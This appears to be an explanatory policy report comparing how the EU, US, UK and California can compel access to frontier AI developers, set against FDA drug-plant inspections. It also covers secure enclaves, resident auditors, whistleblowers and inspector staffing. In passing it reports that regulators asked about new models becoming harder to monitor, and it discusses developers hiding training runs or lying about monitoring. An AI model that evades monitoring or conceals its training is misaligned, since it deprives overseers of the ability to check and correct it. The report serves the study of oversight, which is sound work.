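If a drug plant refuses an FDA inspection, American law treats its drugs as adulterated, and the FDA can keep them off the American market without proving that anything is wrong with them. The FDA has no police powers in India or China, but plants there admit its investigators because they want to keep their American sales.

Sidley's *U.S. FDA Publishes Final Guidance for Remote Regulatory Assessments* (2025), a law firm's summary, explains that a plant violates the drug law if it refuses a compulsory records request, but not if it declines a voluntary remote assessment, such as a video evaluation. If it declines, the FDA may take longer to decide on its applications. The FDA tells the plant at the outset which kind of request it is making, so the plant can't easily claim that it thought a compulsory request was voluntary.

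#### The European Union

The European Commission has two main powers to obtain evidence about general-purpose models. One, under Article 91 of the AI Act, is to request the documentation that the Act requires developers to keep and "any additional information that is necessary for the purpose of assessing compliance". The developer "shall supply the information requested".

The European Commission's *Article 92* covers evaluations of the model itself. The AI Office can carry one out if the information it received was insufficient, or to investigate risks serious enough to affect the whole EU. The Commission can then request access "through APIs or further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code".

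Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), in force since August, the European Commission can demand the weights, the servers that host the model, and the ability to inspect and change the model's state while it runs. Access may extend to "all levels of access granted to employees of the provider". The Commission can also make the developer switch off logging of the evaluators' activity, which would make it harder for the developer to learn the test questions or give the evaluators special treatment.

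On paper, this is far more than any American or British evaluator can demand. But the regulation describes access to a model, and the access must suit the aims of the evaluation. It doesn't clearly entitle officials to read a security team's messages or to see models the developer never offers in Europe.

The European Commission's *Article 101* sets fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for developers that refuse or give misleading answers. In urgent cases, the Commission can also keep a model off the market before formal proceedings begin, but it needs signs of an infringement and a risk of serious damage, whereas the FDA can bar a drug because of the refusal alone.

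The Commission has begun to use the first of these powers. Enforcement started on 2 August 2026, and Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August, in letters titled "Simple request for information". They covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. Elsewhere in the Act, a company may decline a "simple request", although it must not lie if it answers. Article 91 gives no such option, but a developer could use the letters' title to argue that its silence was lawful.

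In September a Commission spokesman warned that the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases (quoted in Cornelißen (2026), *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, reports that the Commission later asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many safety incidents they had had and what they had changed since. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. Uuk also summarises an open letter complaining that the most demanding duties still rest on developers' own declarations and urging the EU to move on to evaluations. This suggests that the Commission had not yet used Article 92, at least publicly.

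#### A right to enter, but only in Europe

A recent amendment to the Act, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu as *Article 75a*, also allows AI Office officials to enter a company's premises, copy data, question staff and seal rooms. If the company obstructs them, national authorities can call the police. The article requires advance notice to the national authority but not to the company, so inspections could be unannounced.

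The power applies only to premises in the EU, and it covers certain AI systems, meaning finished products such as a chatbot, rather than the models underneath them. According to Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, the AI Office directly supervises mainly systems whose maker also built the underlying model, and systems built into very large online platforms or search engines. The AI Office could therefore enter an American developer's European office to investigate its chatbot, but it couldn't enter the Californian building where the company trains its models. Articles 91 and 92 don't mention visits, so a developer that turned officials away in California would not break either of them.

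#### The United States and Britain

A developer can legally turn down the American centre, the White House framework or the British institute. Anthropic declined to give the British institute a new model in September, when the White House had asked it to wait. The British evaluators could infer almost nothing about the model from that refusal.

Some American states have gone further than the federal government. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares laws in California, New York and Illinois on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. California's law, SB 53, also requires large developers to send a state office summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. The developer writes the documents these laws require, so officials still depend on its honesty.

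| Request | May the company refuse? | What evaluators can infer from a refusal |
|---|---|---|
| FDA inspection | No | A serious problem is likely, since refusing costs the company its American sales |
| FDA records request | No | The company has broken the law, but it may be disorganised rather than hiding a fault |
| FDA video evaluation | Yes | Little, especially if the plant offers a visit instead |
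| EU request under Article 91 or 92 | No | The company has probably broken the law and has some reason to risk a fine, which could be a dispute over scope |
| Report that a state law requires | No | The company has broken state law, which is weak evidence about its models |
| American or British voluntary test | Yes | Almost nothing, unless comparable developers all agreed |

### Substitutes for presence

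#### Secure enclaves

Attestation relies on protected hardware, often called a *secure enclave*, that can also hide its contents from the computer's owner. An enclave could let an evaluator test a model without taking the weights, and without showing her tests to the developer:

1. The developer loads the encrypted model, and the evaluator loads her encrypted tests.
2. The chip decrypts both inside the protected area and runs the tests.
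3. Only the results that both sides agreed to release come out.

This would suit a case like Kimi K3, where the British and American evaluators may not have wanted a Chinese company to see their private tests.

Enclaves could also help with some claims about training. An evaluator could have an enclave count the published fixes for ExploitBench's 41 flaws in a model's training data, and receive only the number. The chip would count correctly, but only in the files that the developer had loaded. If staff left out a folder, the count could be zero even though the model had been trained on the fixes. Evaluators would need other evidence that the files were complete, for example from repeating parts of the training with them.

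Charnock and colleagues note that enclaves require everyone involved to be online at the same time. They add that privacy-preserving tools in general must handle large computations more efficiently before developers can rely on them.

The American centre has started research on such methods. NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026) announced an agreement in March with OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops open-source software for running computations on data that organisations can't share with each other. The two plan to study how to evaluate AI when the model, the data or the test must stay confidential. The announcement names no developer and reports no completed evaluation, so it shows interest in the method but not how well it works.

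Even with a perfect enclave, evaluators couldn't settle most claims about a company, because they would learn only about the files inside it. For example, they couldn't find out what the company's engineers let their AI agents do.

#### Resident inspectors

The United States stations government inspectors permanently at nuclear power plants. A California bill, the Assure Act, would similarly place third-party safety auditors inside major AI companies (Washenko, 2026, *California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies*). It would also extend the state's rules to more companies and to the development of models. The bill was still a proposal in early December 2026.

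A resident auditor has a big advantage over a visitor because staff can hide bad practices for a week but not for a year. She would also hear about a new model long before its release and could ask to see it. But she may come to think like the people she works beside, particularly if the company pays her or might hire her later.

The closest arrangement so far began in October, when Anthropic started giving METR's staff access similar to that of its own employees. It is an agreement between only one developer and one nonprofit.

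StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026) reports that Governor Gavin Newsom signed California laws in September that create a state registry of auditors and a framework for independent organisations that assess AI systems. A registry can help the public identify an auditor, but it doesn't show how much a developer let the auditor see.

#### Whistleblowers

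Employees already have the access that evaluators lack. A former executive, for example, alerted the FDA to Ranbaxy.

Legal protection matters because it makes people more willing to speak. Suppose five employees know that a developer has lied about its monitoring. If each has an independent 10 per cent chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is 41 per cent (1 − 0.9⁵). If protection raises each employee's chance to 30 per cent, the chance of at least one report rises to 83 per cent. The five would influence each other, so both figures may be too high.

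SB 53 protects whistleblowers, but Winshell (2025) reports in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments narrowed who qualifies and weakened other safeguards. This could be a serious gap, because the employee who notices a problem may not be covered. For example, an engineer who manages the chips might be the first to see an unexplained training run.

The European AI Office has opened a reporting tool for whistleblowers, according to Mätzler, but it is too early to judge how well it works.

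An employee's tip is more useful as a lead than as proof. An evaluator who knows the date of a hidden training run can ask for the scheduler's records from that week. She learns much less if nobody reports anything, since employees may not know about a hidden run, may be afraid to report it, or may own shares in the company.

### How much inspectors can cover

Regulators with a full right of entry still need people to use it. GAO reports that more than 4,000 drug plants are subject to FDA inspection. At the fiscal year 2023 rate of 1,065 inspections a year, inspecting every plant once would take almost four years. At the 2019 rate, it would take about two and a half. The FDA chooses plants by risk, so it visits some much sooner and others much later.

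The shortage is worst in China, where visits are hardest to replace because the FDA can't rely on the Chinese regulator's reports. In June 2024, seven of the FDA's nine investigator posts there were vacant, although China is one of the two countries with the most foreign plants. Across the agency, investigators have generally left faster than the FDA could replace them, and many of those who remain are relatively inexperienced. According to GAO, the reasons for the departures include frequent travel, pay, heavy workloads and too little training. New investigators may also miss more than experts do, so the number of inspections may overstate what the FDA can detect.

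AI regulators would have far fewer places to visit. The American centre has agreements with five developers, so placing two resident evaluators at each would take a team of ten. Assuming for illustration that each evaluator cost $400,000 a year, the team would cost $4 million a year, which is 40 per cent of the centre's $10 million budget but very little for a government.

Finding inspectors would probably be harder than paying for them. They would have to understand how a frontier developer trains and secures its models, and the companies they inspect would want to hire them. They would also have to stay on site, because AI developers change much faster than drug plants. Z.ai released GLM-5.3 two months after GLM-5.2, and at that pace it could release more than 20 models in the four years that might pass between inspections of a typical drug plant.
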